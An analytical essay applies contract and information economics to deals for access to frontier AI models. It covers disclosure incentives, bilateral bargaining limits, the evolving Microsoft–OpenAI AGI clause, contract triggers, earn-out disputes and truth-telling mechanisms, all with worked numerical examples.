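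Voluntary disclosure is often only partial. In their survey of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues mention that makers of healthier food tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often do not. One reason for silence is the cost of disclosure. If proof costs 8 in the example, developers disclose only models worth more than 16. The undisclosed models are worth between 0 and 16, so the state pays their average value, 8. A developer with a model worth 16 would also keep 8 after paying for proof, so it gains nothing by disclosing. In *Disclosing to informed traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021) found a similar threshold for company managers facing investors who have information of their own. They also found that more public information can make voluntary disclosure more likely, so publishing estimates of a developer's progress need not discourage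 it from disclosing.

For an AI developer, the main cost of disclosure is probably what its competitors learn. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they run internally, but acknowledges that some of this could reveal their strategy. It suggests that developers first tell auditors and regulators which model family an internal model belongs to, publish that after a short delay, and give only normalised or high-level figures for computing power. The proposal is meant for public oversight, but these measures would also help a recipient. If they reduced the cost of proof from 8 to 2, developers would disclose every model worth more than 4. This threshold assumes that the state knows the cost of disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty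 about the cost can lead firms to systematically disclose bad news as well.

Silence is also hard to interpret when the state doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings, and became a starting point for models of this kind of uncertainty. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but one developer in four has not tested its model. Developers who know their models are worth less than about 13.3 now keep silent. Half of the silent developers have no results, and their models are worth 20 on average. The other half are hiding results for models worth 6.7 on average. The state cannot tell the two groups apart and pays all of them 13.3, so developers with bad results receive more than their models are worth.

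*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that an informed party cannot prove that it lacks evidence. A developer can show a test report but can hardly show that no report exists. It can also postpone a test that it expects to go badly and then truthfully say that it has no results. A contract that sets the test date removes this excuse.

Recipients also have private information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller makes a final offer. A state that proved access was worth 40 to it could expect a price close to 40, so it has good reason to reveal as little as possible.

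### When neither side knows what the other would accept

A perfect test of the model would not tell the developer how much the state is willing to pay, or the state how little the developer would take. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this ignorance is enough to prevent some worthwhile deals. A seller owns a single indivisible object that a buyer may want. The theorem assumes that

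- each side knows its own valuation of the object, but knows only the probabilities of the other's, and the two valuations are independent;
- each valuation can fall anywhere in a range, with positive probability density throughout, and the two ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand which side values the object more;
- both sides are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain in money;
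- either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that a deal happens if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The reason is that getting both sides to report their valuations honestly takes outside money. A buyer has no motive to understate its valuation if it always pays the seller's valuation, and a seller has no motive to overstate its own if it always receives the buyer's. But if the state values access at 30 and the developer values it at 20, the state pays 20 and the developer receives 30, so somebody else has to provide the missing 10, which is the entire gain from the deal.

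If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40, the necessary subsidy averages 6.7, as much as the deal is worth on average. Without it, the best possible procedure produces a deal only if the state's valuation exceeds the developer's by at least 10. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple procedure that achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the state's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A developer that values the model at 18 asks for 22, and a state that values it at 26 bids about 20.7. They miss a deal worth 8 because the developer asked for more than its valuation and the state bid less than its own, each hoping for a better price. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gain is lost.

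The theorem doesn't imply that bargaining usually goes badly. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that the loss is at most half the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem also depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each equally likely, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows a perfect outcome is also possible with some other attitudes to money. Real access deals have many terms, such as dates, prices and the number of users, and two parties who cannot agree on one may still agree on another.

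Hidden information prevents some deals and delays others, because a developer can show that its model is strong by waiting instead of through a test. In the example of the strong and weak models, suppose the state offers 6 now or 30 later. A developer with a weak model would gain 4 by accepting now and 28 by accepting later. To make it accept now, the state must delay the larger payment until a gain of 28 is worth less than 4 today, which takes 19 periods with a discount factor of 0.9. A developer with a strong model waits because 6 is too little for it to accept, but by then the joint gain of 16 is worth only about 2.2. Long negotiations may therefore be a sign that the developer has something valuable, and their failure doesn't show that there was nothing to gain.

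### Exclusive rights, first access and overlapping promises

Exclusivity, a promise to supply nobody else, also has a lemons problem. Suppose a developer would earn 15 from other customers with a strong model and 2 with a weak one, while exclusivity is worth an extra 18 or 3 to the state. Exclusivity would benefit both sides whichever model it was. But the state can't tell which model it would get, so it will pay at most an extra 8, the probability-weighted average of its two valuations, and a developer with a strong model will refuse. A low price for exclusivity may therefore be a sign that other customers have little interest in the model.

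Microsoft avoided this problem in its partnership with OpenAI by securing its rights before either company knew how good the later models would be. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years and had exclusive access to its models. The problem arose later, when other cloud companies wanted a share of the business. OpenAI presumably knew best what their offers were worth to it, while Microsoft knew best what its exclusive rights were worth. This is roughly the situation Myerson and Satterthwaite describe.

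In February 2026 OpenAI and AWS announced that AWS would be the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but did not sue. On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms, under which OpenAI may offer all its services through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Foley thinks the amendment seems to formally approve what was already happening.

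Private information could explain why permission came after the fact, but so could Microsoft's reluctance to sue a company it had invested billions in. Wes Miller, an analyst at the consultancy Directions on Microsoft, suggested the new terms should also distract regulators worried about lock-in. His colleague David Berry pointed out that Microsoft can now pick the best models to offer, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud providers. A company that can wait until a model is on sale has much less need to know in advance how good it will be.

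Microsoft kept the right to have OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, its cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot or will not supply the necessary capabilities. This right is fairly easy to check, because Microsoft can see whether a product appeared on another cloud first without knowing what OpenAI has in its laboratory. But because the right covers only released products, it doesn't protect Microsoft if OpenAI never releases a model, and a head start of one day would be worth little. The exception could also cause trouble if OpenAI knew better than Microsoft what a new product required.

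A developer can intend to keep every promise it makes to its partners and still be unable to keep them all. Suppose it has enough computing capacity to fully serve two partners but has promised full service to three. If each needs it half of the time, independently of the others, a partner that asks for full service has a 1 in 12 chance of not getting it. On the day a much better model comes out, all three ask at once and the chance rises to 1 in 3. A partner that sees only its own contract can't tell whether the developer has reserved capacity for it or sold the same capacity to others. It therefore pays less in either case, which penalises a developer that did reserve the capacity. Akerlof counted this among the costs of dishonesty, since dishonest sellers harm the buyers they cheat and also drive honest sellers out of business.

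Exclusive rights can also overlap. When AWS became the exclusive third-party distributor of Frontier, Microsoft still had exclusive access to OpenAI's models. The two promises were compatible only if Frontier, which runs on those models, could be sold separately from them. An outsider cannot judge that without seeing both contracts.

OpenAI's suppliers face a similar uncertainty about its promises to pay. In early 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of cloud orders worth $625 billion, of which 45%, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI has also said it will buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft and Amazon both depend on the same future OpenAI revenue, and neither can see all of the other's contract. An auditor with access to all the contracts could add up OpenAI's commitments without revealing any supplier's terms to its competitors.

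## Can the condition be written so that nobody can dispute whether it has been met?

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The two companies rewrote the condition three times between 2019 and 2026 but never published a test that an outsider could apply.

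### OpenAI as its own judge

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power in return for access to its technology (Reuters, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a nearly identical definition from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of its mission.

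The wording suits a mission statement better than a contract. Reuters points out that "most" has no clear meaning here, that the value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure a system's performance at work before people use it there. Whether a system meets the definition can also depend on which prices are used. Suppose a system can do 60% of today's work, measured by what employers pay for it, and competition then cuts the price of that work to a tenth. If all work was originally worth 100, the work the system can do is now worth 6 and the rest is still worth 40, so the system can do only 13% of the work by value.

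These questions mattered less to OpenAI than to Microsoft because OpenAI would answer them. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that, according to OpenAI's website, the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when the company had achieved AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to leave such a decision to a board but that he saw no legal obstacle.

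OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then withhold its newest models from Microsoft. Microsoft would gain from a late declaration or none. But while OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and machines, it had a good reason to wait. In 2023 Altman said there was still "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI". This reason weakened as OpenAI found other suppliers, including Oracle and Google. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI upon releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Writing code is a small part of economically valuable work, so Microsoft would have had strong grounds to object. It could have sued, but the case might have taken years.

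Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing AGI itself and limited the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). A vote by OpenAI's board could therefore have cut Microsoft off from new models when it had no comparable programme of its own. Landymore adds that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but that Microsoft signed anyway because it was so far behind in AI in 2019.

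### Profit as a measure of intelligence

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. According to the summary Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* mentions that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft therefore seemed to have postponed the end of its rights by many years.

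Accounts differ on how this test related to the older one. The Decoder describes a single definition with two parts: a system must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. Landymore describes a separate milestone called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could also declare, and puts the sum at roughly $92 billion. The difference matters because a second requirement makes an early declaration harder, while a separate milestone gives OpenAI another way to make one.

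Evidence from the Musk trial confirms part of the story. A Microsoft memo of January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to California Insider, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same target. The total of about $100 billion may include returns to other early investors. But the memo concerns Microsoft's return and is not evidence that either company defined AGI by it, and the definition quoted from the 2019 contract does not mention profit. The financial test therefore rests on The Information's reporting. If the test did follow Microsoft's target, it would have become harder to meet each year, because the target was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. Four increases would take it from $92 billion to $191 billion.

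The profit test depended on a forecast rather than on audited profits, because OpenAI's systems needed only the ability to generate $92 billion. A system that earned $5 billion in its first year would fall short if its profits grew by 10% a year, generating about $80 billion over ten years, but would pass with about $102 billion if they grew by 15%. OpenAI would have had reason to prefer the higher forecast, and Microsoft could have lost its rights to new models long before it received its return.

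### From a panel to a calendar

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's consent and stood to lose up to $20 billion of funding without it, so Microsoft was in a strong position to renegotiate. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also reduced what depended on the answer:

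| Right or obligation | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive sale of OpenAI's models to developers through Azure | AGI |
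| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Verified AGI |
| Computing limits on AGI models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Declaration of AGI |

In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) calls the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared a premature declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had much to gain from a declaration, because it paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. Verified AGI would have saved it about $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales, but Microsoft would have kept access to the models. Microsoft still gained from delay in most respects, although an early declaration would have freed it from the computing limits.

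The panel offered no protection against a late declaration, because it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. OpenAI could keep the computing limits in force by withholding a declaration if it came to fear competition from Microsoft's own models more than it minded sharing its revenue. The announcement also named no panel members, gave no criteria and set no limit on the number of declarations. If a panel wrongly approved one premature claim in ten and judged each claim independently, five such claims would give OpenAI a 41% chance of at least one wrong approval. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake would ultimately make the decision.

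The October terms also contained a less obvious trigger. They counted models intended only for research or internal use as research, so Microsoft's rights to them could end by 2030, two years before its rights to products. The length of those rights therefore depended on OpenAI's intentions for a model, which OpenAI knew better than anyone. The effect was limited because OpenAI listed weights and model architecture among the things that did not otherwise count as research. But Nolan reads the terms as denying Microsoft the weights of research models.

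AGI then appeared in a promise to pay OpenAI. In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in the company, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. The companies did not publish the conditions, but Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Amazon's money could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, an early declaration of AGI could have brought OpenAI billions from Amazon and ended its payments to Microsoft, if it satisfied both contracts. The stock-market listing is the better condition because nobody can dispute whether a company's shares have begun trading. It also lets OpenAI collect the money without an argument about AGI.

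On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) stated jointly that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they did not say what the definition was. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced the amendment that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI condition is gone, but OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's research rights in the announcement. If the October wording on those rights still applies, OpenAI could gain something by declaring AGI before 2030.

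The payments now give neither company a reason to prefer an early or a late declaration. GeekWire cites a report that they are capped at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue at a 20% share. OpenAI might be tempted to postpone sales until after 2030, but only if it expected to stay below the cap. Microsoft also profits from OpenAI's success because it is a shareholder, with about 27% of the company after the restructuring.

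A clause like this is easier to sign than to buy out. Suppose the payments are worth 10 a year for five years but stop if AGI arrives. Microsoft puts the chance of that at 5% a year and expects to receive 43. OpenAI puts it at 20% and expects to pay 27. Both are content with the clause, because Microsoft thinks it costs little and OpenAI thinks it is valuable. But if they try to replace the conditional payments with a fixed sum, Microsoft wants at least 43 and OpenAI will pay at most 27. In reality, Altman reportedly thought AGI was close, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. The companies could remove the clause only by changing other terms at the same time.

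### Five kinds of trigger

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a capability threshold, a financial measure, an expert panel and finally a set of dates. These and benchmark scores cover most of the options for a contract.

| Trigger | What it measures badly | Who can manipulate it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold, such as AGI | Usefulness at work, because nobody agrees which tasks count | The developer, by choosing when to test and how to interpret the results |
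| Benchmark score | Any ability the test does not cover | The developer, by training for the test or by holding the score down |
| Revenue | Models the developer uses itself or sells cheaply | The developer, by changing prices or the timing of sales |
| Third party's declaration | Matters outside the third party's own remit | Whoever appoints, pays or informs the third party |
| Calendar date | Technical progress of every kind | Nobody can change the date, but the developer can time a release around it |

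How a developer might manipulate the condition depends on whether meeting it starts or ends access. If access begins when a model reaches a threshold, the developer wants to reach it late, so the recipient should worry about hidden progress. When access ends at the threshold, as Microsoft's did, the recipient should worry about exaggerated progress because the developer wants to reach it early.

With a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the parties can check a score instead of arguing about intelligence. But the developer may still choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Nadella was referring to this sort of problem when he dismissed self-declared AGI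 milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A contract can limit the problem by requiring the developer to deliver the exact version that was tested.

A single pass mark also makes manipulation more profitable than it would be if access increased gradually with the score. Suppose the developer in the worked example must give the state access once a model scores 80 out of 100, and its new model would score 81. Holding the score down by two points saves the developer the 12 that access would cost, and might lose it 1 in sales because the model looks slightly weaker. If access instead grew in proportion to the score, from none at 60 to full access at 100, for instance by allowing more officials to use the model, holding the score down by two points would save only 12 × 2/40 = 0.6. This is less than the 1 in lost sales, so the developer would report the true score.

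Insurers have faced a similar choice between measuring the loss itself and measuring something easier to prove. A catastrophe bond pays its issuer, often an insurer or a government, after a disaster, using money from the investors who bought it. Reuters mentions a five-year legal fight over what one arrangement covered after a hurricane in 2008. Issuers have since moved towards physical measurements, such as wind speed at a particular place. These cause fewer disputes but can fail to match the damage, a problem insurers call basis risk. Jamaica had a $150 million bond that depended on the air pressure in a storm. When Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, the pressure did not fall far enough and the bond paid nothing. It paid in full after Hurricane Melissa the following year.

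A recipient of AI access takes on basis risk whenever it accepts a simple trigger. An auditor can check revenue, for example, but revenue is a poor measure of the value of a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Such a model might be the developer's most valuable and earn nothing directly. Profit is a worse trigger, since a successful developer that spends everything it earns on its next model has none.

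A calendar date has the most basis risk and the least room for dispute. Suppose the promised model has an 80% chance of existing by a fixed date, and the access is worthless if it doesn't. A court can enforce the date, so a state that invests 10 for access worth 30 gains 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14 on average. With a capability trigger, the state would receive access whenever the model was ready, but only if the developer admitted that it was. If the developer admits this with probability *q*, the state gains 30*q* − 10 on average, so the date is better if *q* is below 0.8. A date therefore suits the next ordinary model, which the developer will probably finish roughly on time, much better than it suits a technical breakthrough that might come in two years or in twenty.

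A fixed end date can tempt a developer to delay a release until the contract expires. If Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI finishes a very good model that autumn, OpenAI might prefer to release it in January 2033. A clause covering every model whose training began before the end of 2032 would remove much of this temptation, but Microsoft would have to find out when training began.

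### When the party that owes the money controls the result

Company sales provide a long record of such conditions. Buyers and sellers often disagree about what a business is worth, so some agree on an earn-out, a part of the price that the buyer pays later and only if the business does well. In *Earnouts* (2011), Matthew Cain, David Denis and Diane Denis examined 990 earn-outs from 1994 to 2003. The earn-out averaged about a third of the total price. The contracts varied widely in the measure of performance, the period it covered and the form of payment. The pattern suggested that the parties were trying to limit the uncertainty about value and the risk that one of them would act against the other's interests after the sale. These findings are evidence of what companies agree to, but they don't establish how often buyers paid the earn-outs.

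The second risk arises because the buyer in an earn-out runs the business after the sale and also owes the seller more money if it succeeds. A developer that must grant access once its model reaches a threshold is in the same position. In a 2009 Delaware case, judge Travis Laster wrote that an earn-out often "converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome".

The dispute over Auris Health shows that this can happen even when the trigger is clear. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion at once and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain regulatory and sales milestones. It also promised to put as much effort into them as into its own priority devices. It then made Auris's main robot compete with one it was already developing, and later combined the two projects. The robot missed its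 milestones. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery found that Johnson & Johnson had broken the contract and committed fraud over one milestone, and awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion.

Johnson & Johnson appealed, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision but reversed part of it. One milestone had specified a particular type of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the FDA later required a different type. The lower court had held that Johnson & Johnson's duty extended to the new type, but the Supreme Court declined to add a term that the parties could have written themselves.

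Johnson & Johnson and the sellers of Auris could both see whether the FDA had cleared the robot, but they spent years in court over why it had not and whether the clearance named in the contract still mattered. An AI contract that depended on an outside laboratory's assessment could lead to the same two disputes. The developer might put little effort into the relevant model or never submit it, and the laboratory might replace its test before the model was ready. The contract therefore needs to specify how much effort the developer owes, who must submit the model and by when, and which test replaces one that becomes obsolete. Effort is the hardest of these to specify. The sellers of Auris could compare Johnson & Johnson's treatment of their robot with its treatment of its other products, and an AI contract could likewise define the required effort relative to the share of computing power that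 the developer gives its main project.

An outside authority may also have its own reasons for declaring that a condition has been met. Several governments, including Britain's, had contracts for influenza vaccine that took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The WHO declared one on 11 June 2009 because a new virus had spread widely, although the illness was mild in most people. In 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that scientists who had helped to write the WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that stood to gain. An independent review, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The secrecy made the declaration harder to defend, even though it was probably honest. A panel on AGI with unnamed members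 would have the same difficulty, with more money at stake for the companies that appointed it.

### Contracts that need no technical definition

Biotechnology companies often sell research before anyone can describe the drug that may come of it. A pharmaceutical company that finances the work risks the researchers spending its money on other projects. Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, worked out a contract for this case. The financing company may end the agreement without proving misconduct and then receives broad rights to the research, but it must make a payment to do so.

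Suppose that, in a variant of the worked example, the developer can use the state's data centres for either the promised model or a private project. The state can see which the developer has chosen but cannot prove it. The state may end the agreement at any time. If it does, it owns everything the developer has produced on the machines and pays the developer a fee of 7.

- If the developer has built the promised model, owning it outright is worth 36 to the state. Ending the agreement would leave the state with 36 − 7 = 29, which is less than the 30 it gets from ordinary access. It therefore continues, and the developer gains 8 as before.
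- If the developer has worked on the private project, continuing is worth nothing to the state. The project is worth 14, so the state ends the agreement and keeps 14 − 7 = 7. The developer loses the project and receives only the fee of 7, so it would have done better to build the promised model.

Without the fee, the state would seize the model even from an honest developer. A court has to check only whether the state gave notice and paid the fee. It doesn't need to verify the shortfall, because the contract no longer uses that as a trigger.

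Lerner and Malmendier tested their model on 584 biotechnology research agreements. As the model predicts, financing companies held this combination of termination rights and broad property rights mainly where the contract could not specify a lead product. Anyone who buys access to an AI model that nobody has trained yet has the same difficulty specifying the product. The data are observational, but further tests helped them distinguish their explanation from several others, such as uncertainty about the project's quality.

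The contract would probably work less well for AI. The owner of a drug patent can stop even the company that discovered the drug from using it. A developer that lost its rights to a model would still have its know-how and perhaps a secret copy of the weights, so it would have less to fear from termination. A leading developer with several offers of funding might also refuse to sign.

Another solution is to promise a share of whatever the promisor produces. In 2007 Indonesia stopped giving the WHO samples of bird flu virus because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia expected to be unable to afford. The WHO's member states responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine manufacturer that receives samples signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least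 10% of its pandemic vaccine or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, though negotiators may settle on a figure between 5% and 20%.

When a manufacturer promises a percentage of its vaccine production, nobody has to predict which virus will spread, which vaccine will work or how many doses factories will produce. The commitments apply to doses as the manufacturer produces them, so the manufacturer cannot serve every other customer first. But no influenza pandemic occurred between 2011 and 2025, so there is no evidence that manufacturers would deliver under pressure.

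The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, extends the idea beyond influenza. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share. Governments left the detailed terms to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts that annex. Countries that agree on the percentage can still disagree about what they must share in return and when.

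A developer could similarly promise a state, for example, 10% of the computing capacity on which it runs its best released model, starting on the day of release. The state's access would grow with the developer's business, and neither side would have to decide whether the model was AGI. But the promise would cover only released models, as does Microsoft's right to have OpenAI's products first on Azure. Unlike a vaccine manufacturer, which has little use for doses it doesn't distribute, a developer could use its best model in its own laboratory without releasing it, and would then owe the state no access to it.

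## Can a contract make both sides report truthfully what no court can check?

The ministry in the first section could not prove in court that it had received a second-rate model, though its own engineers and the developer's both knew it had. Economists have designed contracts for this situation that don't require the court to find out how good the model is. The court enforces rules under which a party that lies will lose money, because the other party also knows the truth and gains by exposing the lie.

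### Report, challenge and choice

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) showed that such contracts can achieve almost any outcome the parties want, in at most three stages and, under reasonable conditions, with only two parties. One party reports the fact, and the other may challenge the report. A challenge triggers a fine and then gives the first party two options. It will choose one if its report was true and the other if it was false.

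Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate this with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. In terms of an access deal, suppose a state is buying an exclusive licence to a developer's next model. The licence will be worth 14 if the model is strong and 10 if it is weak, and both sides will know which it is before the state pays. They want the price to equal the value, so they agree on these rules:

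1. The state reports "strong" or "weak". If it reports "strong", it pays 14 and gets the licence.
2. If it reports "weak" and the developer accepts this, the state pays 10 and gets the licence.
3. If the developer challenges a report of "weak", the state pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the licence for 6. If it buys, the developer receives both the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the developer also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the licence, which is worth the same to either of them.

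| What happens | Strong model: state | Strong model: developer | Weak model: state | Weak model: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reports "strong" | 0 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| State reports "weak", developer accepts | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Developer challenges, state buys for 6 | −1 | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| Developer challenges, state refuses | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

Backward induction starts with the state's last choice, which is between paying 6 for the licence and taking an even chance of getting it free. Paying is better only if the licence is worth more than 12, so the state buys if the model is strong and refuses if it is weak. The developer then gets 15 by challenging a lie and −4 by challenging the truth. Since accepting the report would give it 10, it challenges only lies. The state gets −1 by lying about a strong model and 0 by telling the truth, so it tells the truth and nobody pays a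 fine. The fine has to be more than 8, or the state would do at least as well by lying, even when the developer challenged it.

When a promise of access depends on a trigger, the developer is usually the one that must report. In the discussion of hidden information, the strong and weak models cost the developer 24 and 2 to share and are worth 40 and 10 to the state. Suppose the state has already paid, and the developer owes it access once it has a strong model. If the developer says it has only a weak one, the state can challenge by naming a particular model in the developer's laboratory. The developer then pays a fine of 30 and chooses whether to hand over that model for 13. It would sell a weak model at that price but not a strong one, so a refusal shows that it lied, and the state collects the fine. If the developer hands over the model, the state pays the 13 plus a fine of 30, which deters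 false challenges. A developer hiding a strong model would lose 30, more than the 24 it would have cost to deliver it.

A court can enforce this contract without judging whether the model is strong, but it must be able to tell whether the developer delivered the model the state named. Otherwise the developer could take the 13 and provide something worse.

### Contracts for things nobody can describe yet

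Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, used this kind of mechanism to question a common explanation for gaps in contracts, that the parties cannot describe the future in advance. They argued that the parties need to foresee only how much they might gain or lose. The parties can agree in advance how to divide those gains, then fill in the technical details once the product exists, with challenges to keep both sides honest. Being unable to describe the product beforehand, or to prove the details to a court later, then need not limit what they can achieve.

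Their simplest illustration suits AI well because the contract would not have to define "frontier". A seller describes a product once it exists, and the buyer either takes it at a price fixed in advance or rejects it and pays nothing. If the state in the worked example agreed to pay 30 for a model it accepted, the developer would gain 18 by offering the right model and nothing by offering a useless one. The developer could share the gain by paying the state a sum at signing.

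If Maskin and Tirole are right, it matters much less who owns the data centres, since Grossman and Hart's argument about ownership depends on contracts having gaps. But Maskin and Tirole's result requires that both parties learn the relevant facts, that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible, and, in the basic version, that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin acknowledges in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that a failure to describe the future can matter when these conditions do not hold.

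The mechanism also works only for facts that affect what somebody wants. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker who makes an effort produces a blue widget and one who shirks produces a red one. A contract written in advance could pay for blue widgets. But if nobody thought of colour beforehand, no later challenge can reveal it, because neither party cares what colour the widget is. Whether a developer gave a promised model its fair share of computing power may be a fact of the same kind. Once the model is finished, both sides care about its quality but may not care how much effort went into it, so the contract has to define the effort in advance.

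Maskin and Tirole wanted to know what fully rational parties could achieve, and did not expect anyone to sign contracts like these. They concluded that economists who assume simpler contracts need a better reason, perhaps one based on the limits of human reasoning.

### When both sides would rather tear up the contract

The fines deter lies only if the parties would pay them. Hart and Moore's models assume that the parties can renegotiate instead. A court normally gets involved only if one party sues, so nobody stops the parties from replacing their contract if both agree.

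In the licence example, suppose the state has lied about a strong model, the developer has challenged the lie and the state has paid its fine. The state would now gain 8 by buying the licence for 6. If it refuses, it has an even chance of a licence worth 14, which is worth 7 on average, and the developer owes the third party 9. The state and the developer can agree to cancel that payment and split the 9. The state then gets 7 + 4.5 = 11.5, so it refuses even though the challenge was valid. The developer gets 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 10 it would have had by accepting the lie, so it doesn't challenge and the state can call every model weak.

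The simpler contract has the same weakness. The hold-up problem arises again, but here it hurts the developer, because the state can reject a good model at 30 and then offer 21, the midpoint between the developer's cost and the state's valuation.

As defences, Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry out its stages before an arbitrator. They could also agree that whoever reveals a secret second contract collects a large penalty from the other, so that neither would dare sign one. Hart pointed out that they might get round this by dealing through a middleman. Another defence is to replace the fine for a failed challenge with a large gamble between the parties, such as a coin toss in which the challenger either pays or receives 100. A challenger that dislikes risk would want to avoid the gamble, while an opponent that doesn't mind risk would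 gain nothing from it on average and so have no reason to make a valid challenge fail.

These defences are more plausible for companies than for states. Two governments can cancel any treaty they have signed with each other, and no registry could stop them. Even companies may not want a contract they cannot change, because AI develops unpredictably. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, could not have dropped their AGI condition under such a contract. Common-law courts are also reluctant to enforce penalties out of all proportion to the harm done, which limits how large a fine the parties could rely on.

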